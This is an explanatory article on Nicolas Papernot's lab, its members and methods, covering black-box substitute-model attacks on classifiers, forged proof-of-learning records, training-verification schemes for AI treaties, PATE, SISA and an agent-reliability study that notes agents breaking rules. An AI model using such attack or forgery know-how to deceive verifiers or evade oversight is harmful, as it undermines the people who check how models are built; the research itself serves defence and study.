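# Nicolas Papernot's influence: his students, the CleverHans Lab and the methods that spread

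## Papernot, the CleverHans Lab and where its members went

Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. He is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a faculty member at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city, and he leads the CleverHans Lab, a research group. He helped create four methods that later researchers have built on or attacked: substitute-model attacks, which use a local imitation of a model to attack it; PATE, which trains a model on noisy votes to protect private data; SISA, which reduces the computation needed to remove someone's data from a trained model; and proof-of-learning, a log that lets an outsider check that a training run took place. Much of his influence also comes from people who spent time in his group, some of them for a single summer.

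### Models, memorisation and adversarial examples

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A small image classifier may have thousands of weights, and a large language model may have billions. The function takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Training sets the weights automatically, using a collection of examples (the training data) and a loss, which measures how far the model's output on an example is from the right answer.

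The standard training procedure is gradient descent. The computer works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This list of slopes is the gradient. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step is:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a training run repeats the step thousands or millions of times. Every example affects the weights, and each step starts from weights that all the earlier examples have shaped. The effects of different examples therefore mix, which makes it hard to remove one person's data from a finished model.

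Models can also memorise training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss on those examples, whether the model learns a general rule or stores them individually. A general rule is enough for most examples, but the only way to get an odd one right, such as a mislabelled photograph or a phone number that appears on one web page, is to store it. Large models have the capacity to do this. They therefore tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones, and an outsider can sometimes use that gap to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. Language models sometimes reproduce whole passages from their training text.

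An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person sees nothing unusual. An attacker who has the model's weights can find one with the gradient calculation used in training. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε, in the direction that the gradient shows will raise the loss. Each change is invisible, but the effects add up across a photograph's many pixels. In a statement for the Steacie Prize, a Canadian research award, Papernot (2025) recalled showing that such attacks also work with only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and see answers but knows nothing about the model's internals. On its *Nicolas Papernot* page, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) credits him and his collaborators with the first practical attacks of this kind on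 deep neural networks.

### From Penn State to Toronto

Papernot studied engineering at the École Centrale de Lyon and took his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University, where Patrick McDaniel supervised him and he held a Google-funded fellowship. According to the Vector Institute's *Nicolas Papernot* page, he then spent a year at Google Brain, at the time one of Google's AI research groups. He moved to Toronto in the autumn of 2019 and still works part-time at Google DeepMind. His Toronto appointment now covers computer science, electrical engineering and, unusually for a researcher who became known for breaking image classifiers, the Faculty of Law.

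The lab shares its name with CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks. The conference Applied ML Days introduced Papernot as a co-author and described the library's purpose as benchmarking machine learning in adversarial settings. If every research team writes its own version of an attack, a team with a weak version will conclude that its defence is strong. A shared implementation makes the teams' claims comparable.

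CleverHans is named after Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner, and that it failed when it could not see anyone who knew the answer. A classifier with an excellent test score may also depend on cues that have little to do with the task, and adversarial examples are one way to find out whether it does.

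### Who trained in the group

In April 2026, Papernot's homepage listed 54 former members of his group. Only three were doctoral students in the group. Eighteen were undergraduates, fourteen were interns (four at Google), eight were visiting doctoral students and five were postdocs; most of the rest were master's students. The number of former doctoral students is small partly because the group began in 2019 and doctorates take years. Another nine doctoral students were listed as current members.

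The table covers the eleven people whose work matters most for the methods in later sections. Their jobs are taken from the same homepage, except for Hengrui "Nick" Jia's new job, which is announced on Jia's personal page. Some entries are probably out of date, because the homepage still lists one former student at Twitter, which changed its name in 2023.

| Member | Role in the group | Listed post |
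|---|---|---|
| Stephan Rabanser | Doctoral student, 2020–2025 | Postdoc, Princeton University |
| Hengrui "Nick" Jia | Doctoral student since 2020 | Joins the National University of Singapore in 2027 |
| Mohammad Yaghini | Doctoral student since 2020 | Still in the group |
| Anvith Thudi | Doctoral student since 2022 | Still in the group |
| Ilia Shumailov | Postdoc from 2021 | Google DeepMind and University of Oxford |
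| Adam Dziedzic | Postdoc, 2020–2023 | Assistant professor, CISPA (Germany) |
| Franziska Boenisch | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Assistant professor, CISPA (Germany) |
| Varun Chandrasekaran | Visiting doctoral student, 2019 | Assistant professor, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Christopher Choquette-Choo | Undergraduate, 2019–2020 | Research scientist, OpenAI |
| Lucas Bourtoule | Master's student, 2019–2021 | Security engineer, Trail of Bits |
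| Pratyush Maini | Intern, summer 2020 | Doctoral student, Carnegie Mellon University |

Some members held more than one role over time. An older member page of the CleverHans Lab lists Thudi as a mathematics undergraduate and Boenisch as an intern, so both came back at a more senior level. People who stayed only briefly could also contribute a lot. Bourtoule was a master's student when he became first author of the paper that introduced SISA, and his co-authors included Chandrasekaran, who was at the lab for one autumn, and Choquette-Choo, who was still an undergraduate.

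That summer, Maini worked with Yaghini and Papernot to develop dataset inference, a method for determining whether someone has stolen a model. Suppose a company trains a model on private data and a rival then releases one that behaves suspiciously like it. The rival may have copied the weights or trained on the company model's answers. Either way, some of the original model's extra confidence on its training examples tends to carry over, so those examples sit further from the rival model's decision boundary, the line at which it switches from one label to another. The difference on a single example is too small to prove anything, so the owner measures the distance for a batch of the private training examples and a batch of similar examples that the company's model never trained on, then runs a statistical test on the two averages. A clear difference suggests that the rival's model was derived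 from the private data. But if the two batches differ for some other reason, such as having been collected in different years, the test may wrongly flag a model that wasn't stolen.

Maini, Jia, Dziedzic and Papernot extended the idea to language models in 2024. Maini also worked, without Papernot, on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark that trains language models on facts about invented people and then tests whether they can be made to forget some of those facts. Because the people are invented, the researchers know exactly what the model could have learned about them and from where. The forgetting methods they tried did not work well.

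Yaghini (2022) described dataset inference and proof-of-learning as parts of one problem, the governance of machine learning, and has since moved towards regulation itself. A 2025 paper with Papernot and others treats regulation as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party must rely on another whose actions it cannot fully observe. Jia helped write the original proof-of-learning paper and later co-wrote a critique of the method, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Fang, another of the lab's doctoral students, lists the two of them as equal first authors of the critique.

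Boenisch and Dziedzic led work on federated learning, in which hospitals or phones keep their data locally and send only weight updates to a central server. With Papernot and others, they showed that these updates, which many people took to be private, can reveal individual training examples to a server that tampers with the model it sends out. The updates reveal less to a server that follows the protocol.

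Thudi's papers are more reassuring. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation, and it is usually achieved in training by adding noise to every gradient step. The amount of noise is based on the worst case. *Gradients Look Alike*, which Thudi wrote with Jia, Shumailov, Papernot and another colleague, found that this often overstates the privacy leak, because many examples push the weights in nearly the same direction and removing one makes little difference. The CleverHans Lab's *Anvith Thudi* page also lists two 2025 papers on unlearning, the removal of chosen data from a trained model. Chandrasekaran also returned to unlearning in a 2025 paper with Papernot on cryptographic proof that a company has removed the data. Choquette-Choo, with Papernot among the co-authors, helped show in 2025 that a language model can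 complete a text word for word without having trained on it, which makes it harder to infer a model's training data from its output.

### Rabanser and the reliability of agents

In the Toronto doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) studied selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser completed the doctorate under Papernot and moved to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to a University of Minnesota seminar notice (CSE DSI, 2026). Since then, Rabanser has worked with Princeton colleagues and without Papernot.

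In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools, have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, general assistant work and airline customer service. They ran each task five times under identical conditions, then reworded the instructions, injected faults into the tools and changed data formats.

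One of their measures shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the user knows what to expect from either. An agent that succeeds on three of the five scores 0.04.

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Recent models are better at predicting whether they will succeed, and they break rules less often. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is narrow, since it comes from two benchmarks with one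 software set-up for each. The result may not hold for models released since.

### Model collapse

The best-known paper by a former member is probably *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* with Papernot as one of its six authors. They gave the name model collapse to the way models degrade when each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 115 to 34. The model then generated an artificial dataset of the same size, the next generation trained on that, and so on. With no real text kept, perplexity rose again. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different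 colours. When each generation kept a random 10% of the real data, the damage was minor.

Sampling explains much of this. In a dataset of M examples, anything with a probability below 1/M appears less than once on average. If it is missing, the next model cannot learn it, and in a closed loop it never returns. Rare material therefore disappears first, and variety keeps shrinking afterwards.

The main objection is that nobody trains models this way. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output accumulated alongside the original data. Schaeffer argued more bluntly in *Comments on Shumailov et al* that collapse appears when researchers induce it by methods that do not match practice.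 Shumailov and colleagues had themselves reported in *Nature* that keeping real data helps, but the headlines mostly left this out.

Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams looked at the same graph, in which errors doubled and then levelled off, and one called it collapse while the other said collapse had been avoided. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses a strict definition and proves that mixing in real data does not generally remove the harm as long as a fixed share of the training data is synthetic. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulating data protects well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway.

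The dispute had narrowed by late 2026. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed a loop in which real and generated data arrive mixed, with no labels to tell them apart, and a simple statistical model (a Gaussian) is refitted to all the data so far. They proved that the estimates converge on the truth exactly when the real fractions of the batches, each weighted by the batch's share of the pool so far, add up to infinity over time. For batches of equal size, those weights shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, a series whose sum has no limit, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. However, learning slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and it slows without limit as the real share approaches zero. This does not contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, where the synthetic data come from a source that stays wrong, because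 here the source improves as real data arrive.

A Gaussian is much simpler than a language model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still treats collapse as a practical risk wherever people reuse synthetic data without monitoring the mix. But the popular claim that AI text on the web will ruin every future model has little support left. The loss of rare material is a more serious worry, and Schaeffer and colleagues, otherwise the sharpest critics, accept it as a real threat.

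### Institutions

Papernot co-founded the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) and was programme co-chair for its first two editions, in 2023 and 2024. The conference has continued under other chairs, with its fourth edition in 2026, and his group publishes there regularly. He is also programme co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy for 2026 and 2027. That conference is older and larger than SaTML, and the SISA and proof-of-learning papers appeared there.

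Papernot also co-directs the research programme that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body. CIFAR receives money from the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec. He has held one of its AI chairs since 2019, the year he arrived in Toronto.

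## Substitute-model attacks and proof-of-learning

Anyone who can query a model can train a substitute on its outputs. The substitute can help an attacker find inputs that fool the original model. It can also compete with the original, in which case the owner may have to prove who trained which model. Papernot worked on substitute-model attacks as a doctoral student in 2016 and on proof-of-learning in Toronto in 2021.

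### An attacker who sees only labels

The gradient method for finding adversarial examples needs the model's weights, which companies that sell predictions keep on their own servers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) studied what an attacker could do without the weights. The attacker can send the model any input but gets back only one label, without probabilities. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or training data, but knows roughly what the task is, such as reading handwritten digits, and has a few examples of it.

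The plan is to train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it, where the weights are known, and send those to the target. The difficulty is finding training data for the substitute. Asking the target about every possible image is hopeless, since an image of M pixels with K shades each has K^M versions. Random noise did not work either, probably because it looks nothing like the images that the target learned from. Papernot and colleagues therefore used the substitute itself to choose the next questions, in a loop:

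1. Send the current images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
3. Make one new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set and start again.

The third step uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how much each of the substitute's outputs would change if each pixel changed a little. With F for the substitute, O(x) for the target's label on image x and λ for the step size, the new image is:

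x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[O(x)])

The method uses only the sign of each slope, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. The new images lie in the directions in which the substitute's output is changing, where another label from the target is most informative.

Each image produces one more, so the set doubles every round. A hundred starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries, enough to be expensive or attract attention. Extending only a fixed random sample of the images in later rounds cut the ten-round total to 3,600 queries.

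To test the attack, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a deep neural network on them without revealing its workings. The network classified about 95% of ordinary digits correctly, but it misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with a substitute model whose training started from 150 other digits in the same collection. In case the similarity between the two sets had helped the attack, the team repeated it starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, and the network still misclassified 78.72% of the examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples after only 800 queries each.

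These figures come from three target models that the researchers had created on their own accounts, so they attacked real commercial services but no product that anyone was using. The Amazon model was a logistic regression, a simple type of classifier that resists adversarial examples poorly. The attack changed pixels by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which is noticeable, though a person can still read the digits.

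### Why the errors transfer

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, a property called transferability. In the simplest attack, the change to each pixel depends only on the sign of the gradient at that pixel. Two models whose gradients had the same signs everywhere would therefore have identical adversarial examples, even if their weights were very different.

Papernot and colleagues compared the signs for substitutes and a target over 10,000 digits. A statistical test for dependence gave scores above 61,000 for every substitute, against 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digits are. Substitutes that agreed less with the target produced less transferable attacks. This is good evidence that sign agreement and transferability are linked, although the team left a formal explanation to later work.

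A substitute doesn't have to be very accurate to produce attacks that work on the target model, so building one is much easier than making a copy good enough to sell. The substitute that began with trackpad drawings classified only 67% of digits correctly. On traffic signs, attacks from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71%.

The result also undermined several defences, including defensive distillation, which Papernot had helped develop. Defensive distillation flattens a model's gradients around its training examples. This stopped attackers who computed adversarial examples directly on the protected model, but not those who computed them on a substitute whose gradients had not been flattened. Papernot and colleagues called this kind of defence gradient masking, because it hides the directions in which a model is weak without removing the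 weakness.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, did better when those examples were strong enough. A model trained on examples with small changes still misclassified up to 71% of the transferred examples. A model trained on examples with changes as large as the attacker's misclassified 1.3%, though larger changes raised the rate to about 10%.

### From fooling a model to copying it

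Substitute models and transfer were both known before 2016. Earlier researchers had shown that adversarial examples transfer between architectures, but they trained the second model on a large labelled dataset. Others had used a substitute to evade a detector of malicious PDF files, but they also had labelled data and knew which features the detector used. A genetic algorithm had evaded malware classifiers using their output probabilities, and took six days to find 500 variants. Papernot and colleagues developed an attack that needed neither a large labelled dataset nor the probabilities, and kept the number of queries low.

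Florian Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to recover the exact weights of models behind commercial services. By Papernot and colleagues' account, they needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small neural network, or about 49 queries per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would take nearly 50 billion. The 2016 attack used 2,000 queries for substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters, but it did not promise an accurate copy. It also needs more data for more complex tasks. The traffic-sign experiments, with colour images and 43 classes, started from 500 or 1,000 images instead of 100. Matching everything a very large model can do would take far more queries than building a substitute that only shares some of its mistakes.

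Later researchers did try to copy models accurately, in work known as model extraction. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work and reports that most extraction attacks on deep networks follow the outline of the 2016 attack. The attacker gathers or generates inputs, has the victim model label them, and trains a new model on the result. Companies that sell access to language models face the same problem, because customers can train other models on the answers.

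An owner can reveal less in each answer, but that makes the service less useful to honest customers, and the 2016 attacker needed only labels. Owners can instead try to identify the copy afterwards. Some plant a watermark, a set of unusual inputs to which only their model gives a particular response, but this changes the training, and thieves have found ways to remove the watermark. Maini's dataset inference looks for traces of the private training data instead. Jia and colleagues proposed that the owner keep a record of the training.

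### What a proof-of-learning contains

Proof-of-learning borrows from proof-of-work, in which Bitcoin miners solve a puzzle to show that they have spent computing power. Training a neural network already takes a great deal of computation, and it produces a series of intermediate weights that only the trainer has seen. A thief who steals the finished weights doesn't get the intermediate ones.

The trainer, or prover, saves four things:

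- the model's weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints
- which training examples went into each step, in order
- a cryptographic signature of those examples, so that nobody can swap them later
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the type of model

The prover encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The timestamp stops a thief who copies the log from claiming to have been first.

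If a dispute arises, the verifier first checks that the initial weights look random. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. In the experiments, weights failed the check after an average of seven training steps on one image dataset and after a single step on another. A prover who started from an existing model must also supply a proof for that model.

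The verifier then picks some checkpoints, loads the weights W_t and repeats the next k steps with the logged data and settings. This gives recomputed weights W′_{t+k}, which the verifier compares with the logged weights W_{t+k}. The segment passes if:

d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) ≤ δ

Here d is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets beforehand.

The tolerance is necessary because graphics processors and their software introduce tiny numerical differences that accumulate during training, so repeating a run never gives quite the same weights. Jia and colleagues measured the effect by retraining a small image classifier with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. After one step the difference was negligible. After the full 78,000 steps, the distance between the two sets of weights was about 96% of the distance between two independently trained models.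 Software settings that remove some of the randomness lowered this to 57%, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. The check has to work on short segments because a verifier who reran the whole training could not tell an honest prover's model from one trained independently.

Shorter segments between checkpoints can also save the verifier work, though they require the prover to store more. Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the largest changes between checkpoints in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because they expected a forger's shortcuts to produce large changes. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and one check per epoch, the verifier in their set-up would repeat 20,000 of the 78,000 steps, about a quarter. With only one checkpoint per epoch, as is common in ordinary training, the verifier would have to repeat every step.

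Jia and colleagues argued that proof-of-learning was secure because a training record is hard to reconstruct from the final weights. A forger would have to undo gradient descent one step at a time, with each undone step taking at least as much computation as a training step, and arrive at initial weights that look random. The researchers tried several such strategies and found none that took less computation than honest training, but they had not shown that every possible forgery would take that much.

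Proof-of-learning also works better against copied weights than against substitute models. Someone who copies the weights has no record of the training, but someone who trains a substitute on the victim model's outputs can truthfully log that training. A dispute over a substitute would have to be decided by the dates and the source of the labels.

### Two attacks on the proof

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the first refutation, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, which showed that a false proof could pass verification and take less time to produce than honest training. Like Jia and colleagues, they assumed that the forger has the training data and can alter it. Their forgeries passed on three image datasets and were still faster to produce when the forger had the weakest of four graphics processors and the honest trainer had the strongest.

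Papernot's group then examined both claims. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) agreed with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion but not with all of their evidence. One of the attacks did not work for either team. Another needed widely spaced checkpoints, so the verifier, who sets the spacing, could defeat it by choosing a shorter interval. However, Fang and colleagues also found weaknesses that no such adjustment would fix, and false proofs that took a small fraction of the computation the earlier ones required.

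They traced the problem to false assumptions in the scheme. One was that a single fixed tolerance could separate hardware noise from cheating throughout a training run. Another was that the largest changes could represent all the others. This fails because a forger who knows which steps the verifier will check can make sure that those steps are genuine.

A third assumption has held up so far: nobody who has only the finished weights can find a completely valid trail to them with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues tried to break it by reordering the training data and by inventing new data. Both attempts failed, but they could not prove the assumption either. A deep network's loss has many low points, and a training run may settle in any of them. Guaranteeing security would require knowing whether seeing one low point helps somebody reach it with less computation, and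 nobody has a theory of deep learning that answers this. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version was out of reach until such a theory existed.

They improved the scheme in practice, though neither of their measures proves it secure. Replacing the fixed tolerance with one that varies with the size of each step stopped every attack known at the time. They also recommended that provers commit cryptographically to all their data before anyone asks to see it.

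### From ownership disputes to rules on training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the idea to checking compliance with laws and treaties that limit how powerful models are trained. It proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to each snapshot. The record could reveal how much computation went into the model and what data it learned from.

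Shavit took the record and the rerunning of segments directly from Jia and colleagues, but applied them against a much stronger opponent. A thief has only the final weights and gives up if forging a record takes more compute than training, whereas a developer hiding a forbidden training run has the true record to work from and may be willing to use twice the compute to avoid getting caught. Shavit defined this as a separate, harder problem and left it open, but noted two advantages for the inspector. The developer has to commit to a record without knowing which tests will follow, so inspectors can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. The two sides can also rerun segments on an isolated group of chips that both trust, so that the developer's data never leaks.

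*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) keeps proof-of-learning's method of rerunning segments of training, but also requires the developer to fix the random seed and the order of the data in advance. This leaves much less room to invent a false training history. Choi and Duvenaud were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, as was Papernot.

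They also added a cheap test based on memorisation. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they measured:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

A high value means the model does unusually well on d. In experiments with small language models, the value peaked at the checkpoint just after the model trained on d and then faded. If a developer claims to have used certain data in a segment and the peak is missing, the claim is probably false. The verifier can apply the test to every segment because it only requires running the model on a sample of examples, without any retraining.

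Choi and colleagues reported that their tools, using as little as 1.3% of the computation in the original training run, caught all the published attacks on proof-of-learning that could work at scale. They did not claim that the tools were provably robust. A verifier who checks only a sample will also almost certainly miss a lie about a handful of examples, which matters if the amount of forbidden material is small.

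The main rival to this approach is a cryptographic proof that the training computation was correct, which would not require rerunning the training. Zhang and colleagues had suggested it as a secure replacement for the original design, but conceded that the overhead would be overwhelming. In 2023, Shavit rejected it as too slow for large models, and so did Choi and colleagues. Largely for that reason, they kept proof-of-learning, which has known security flaws but requires few changes to how a developer trains a model.

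Policy researchers have since treated proof-of-learning as promising but unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with the first formal definition, and lists scaling it up and making it withstand forgery as unsolved problems. It also mentions the other use they originally proposed, checking the work of separate machines that train one model together, any of which might be faulty or malicious. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found more generally that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but argued that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them.

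The most detailed plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives proof-of-learning a supporting role. It describes six largely independent ways to check what states do with thousands of AI chips, and proof-of-learning belongs to the one that uses sensors outside the chips. A trusted set of computers would rerun parts of the declared training to confirm that it happened as described. Power meters would be used to estimate the data centre's total computing, and a gap between that total and the declared work would suggest a hidden project.

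This arrangement relies less on the log than Jia and colleagues did, since a forger would also have to fool the meters. But four years after Zhang and colleagues first raised the problem of data and code designed to fool partial reruns, Baker and colleagues still list detecting them among the problems that researchers have to solve. Until researchers solve these problems, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the checks based on chips and sensors. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which are also among the six, could start with relatively little preparation.

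## PATE and SISA: splitting training data for privacy and deletion

PATE and SISA control how much one person's data affects a model. Both split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and combine the models' answers by vote. PATE does this to limit the influence of every record, while SISA does it so that a record's influence can be removed completely without retraining on all the remaining data.

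### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two datasets, d and d′, that differ in one training example. A randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so an observer can learn very little about the record. At ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, which is a weak worst-case guarantee. The δ term allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. Researchers often call ε a privacy budget because each answer computed from the same data uses up some of it.

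### How PATE works

Papernot developed PATE at Google with Martín Abadi, Úlfar Erlingsson, Ian Goodfellow and Kunal Talwar. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, divided the private data into as many as 250 parts and trained a "teacher" model on each. To label a new image x, every teacher votes. The system adds random noise to each label's vote count and releases only the winner:

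f(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

Here n_j is the number of votes for label j, and Lap(1/γ) is a random number from a Laplace distribution peaked sharply at zero. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy. Each record belongs to only one teacher's part of the data, so changing a record can change at most one teacher's vote.

The teachers have to stay private because they may have memorised their data and because each answer they give uses up some of the privacy budget. They therefore label a limited number of public images, and a "student" model trains on those. People can query the student as often as they like, or even inspect its weights, without learning more about the private data than the budget allows.

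Strong agreement among the teachers costs little privacy, as a small example shows. Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, with γ = 0.05, the value in the experiments. If one label leads by g votes, the chance that the noise reverses the result is:

(2 + γg) / (4e^(γg))

With a vote of 220 to 30, the chance of a reversal is 0.022%. Changing one record could make the vote 219 to 31, which would raise the chance to 0.024%. The same label almost always wins, so seeing it reveals almost nothing about the record. With a vote of 130 to 120, the chance of a reversal is 37.9%, and one switched vote raises it to 40.2%, so the outcome depends noticeably on a single teacher.

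Papernot and colleagues included this effect when they calculated privacy loss. For 100 labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accounting for agreement reduced the calculated loss from ε = 5.80 to 2.04. For 1,000 labels on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it reduced the loss from about 26 to 8.19. Because this calculation depends on the private votes, publishing the result also leaks a little private information. The 2016 figures don't include the noise needed to prevent that.

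The students were more accurate than the votes they learned from. On MNIST, the average teacher got 83.9% right and the noisy vote got 93.2%. The student reached 98.0% because it also learned from thousands of unlabeled images.

### What changed in 2018

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces far fewer extreme values. It also added a noisy check on whether the leading label has enough teacher votes, and the system releases a label only if the check passes. The check uses some of the privacy budget, but it filters out close votes, which would use the most. Close votes are also the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them improves accuracy.

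The table compares the original PATE method with the 2018 version, which answers only when teachers agree. Glyph is a dataset of images of 150 symbols, and at least 10% of the images are mislabelled.

| Dataset | Method | Labels used | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
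| SVHN | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | 2016 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Another variant also skips questions that the student can already answer. It lowered ε on Glyph to 0.84, with 73.2% accuracy. That is a strong privacy guarantee on a messy dataset, but it required 5,000 teachers and about 65 million training images.

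The main alternative is DP-SGD, which adds noise to every gradient step during training. Abadi and others had reached 97% on MNIST with it at ε = 8, so PATE did better on both accuracy and privacy, although the DP-SGD result started from a weaker model. PATE also works with any kind of teacher, because it uses only their votes, and it suits data that institutions hold separately and cannot pool. But unlike DP-SGD, it requires public data resembling the private data, and enough private data to train hundreds of competent teachers.

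### From limiting influence to removing it

Differential privacy doesn't give people a way to withdraw their data. Every record still has a small influence on the model, and reducing that influence to zero would stop the model from learning anything. The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang (2015), according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022). Cao and Yang's algorithm suited simpler models but did not extend well to deep neural networks.

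*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) set a strict standard for removing a record's influence from a trained model. Unlearning succeeds if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the record from the start. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on the same data give different weights.

Retraining from scratch meets this standard, so it counts as exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to come close to meeting it. SISA is also exact, but it retrains on less data.

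The company divides its data into shards, with each record in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. It also divides each shard into slices and trains the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice. A majority vote combines the models' answers. To delete a record, the company loads the weights saved just before it added the record's slice and retrains that model from there without the record. The other models were not trained on the record, so they stay as they are.

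Most of the saving comes from the shards. Slicing makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average, however many slices there are, because deleting a record from an early slice still requires retraining on everything after it. Slicing also requires storage for all the saved weights.

With 20 shards, one request requires retraining on 5% of the data. If 18 random requests arrive in a batch, some will fall in the same shard, and the expected number of affected shards is:

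20 × (1 − 0.95^18) ≈ 12

The company then has to retrain on about 60% of the data. With 60 requests, it has to retrain on about 95%, which removes almost all of the saving.

### What SISA saved and what it cost

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch. SISA handled 8 requests on Purchase, a set of shopping records, 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on SVHN 2.45 times faster. Both models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

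SISA did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 39 requests would be expected to affect about 17 of the 20 shards, and the speed-up was only 1.36 times. Top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 percentage points.

SISA lost less accuracy when the models started from one already trained on public data. The team used SISA to adapt a model trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images in 100 classes. With ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than 1 point and ordinary accuracy by about 4. Starting from a pretrained model is closer to how companies build models, but it makes only the adaptation data easy to delete. Removing a photograph from ImageNet would still mean retraining the starting model.

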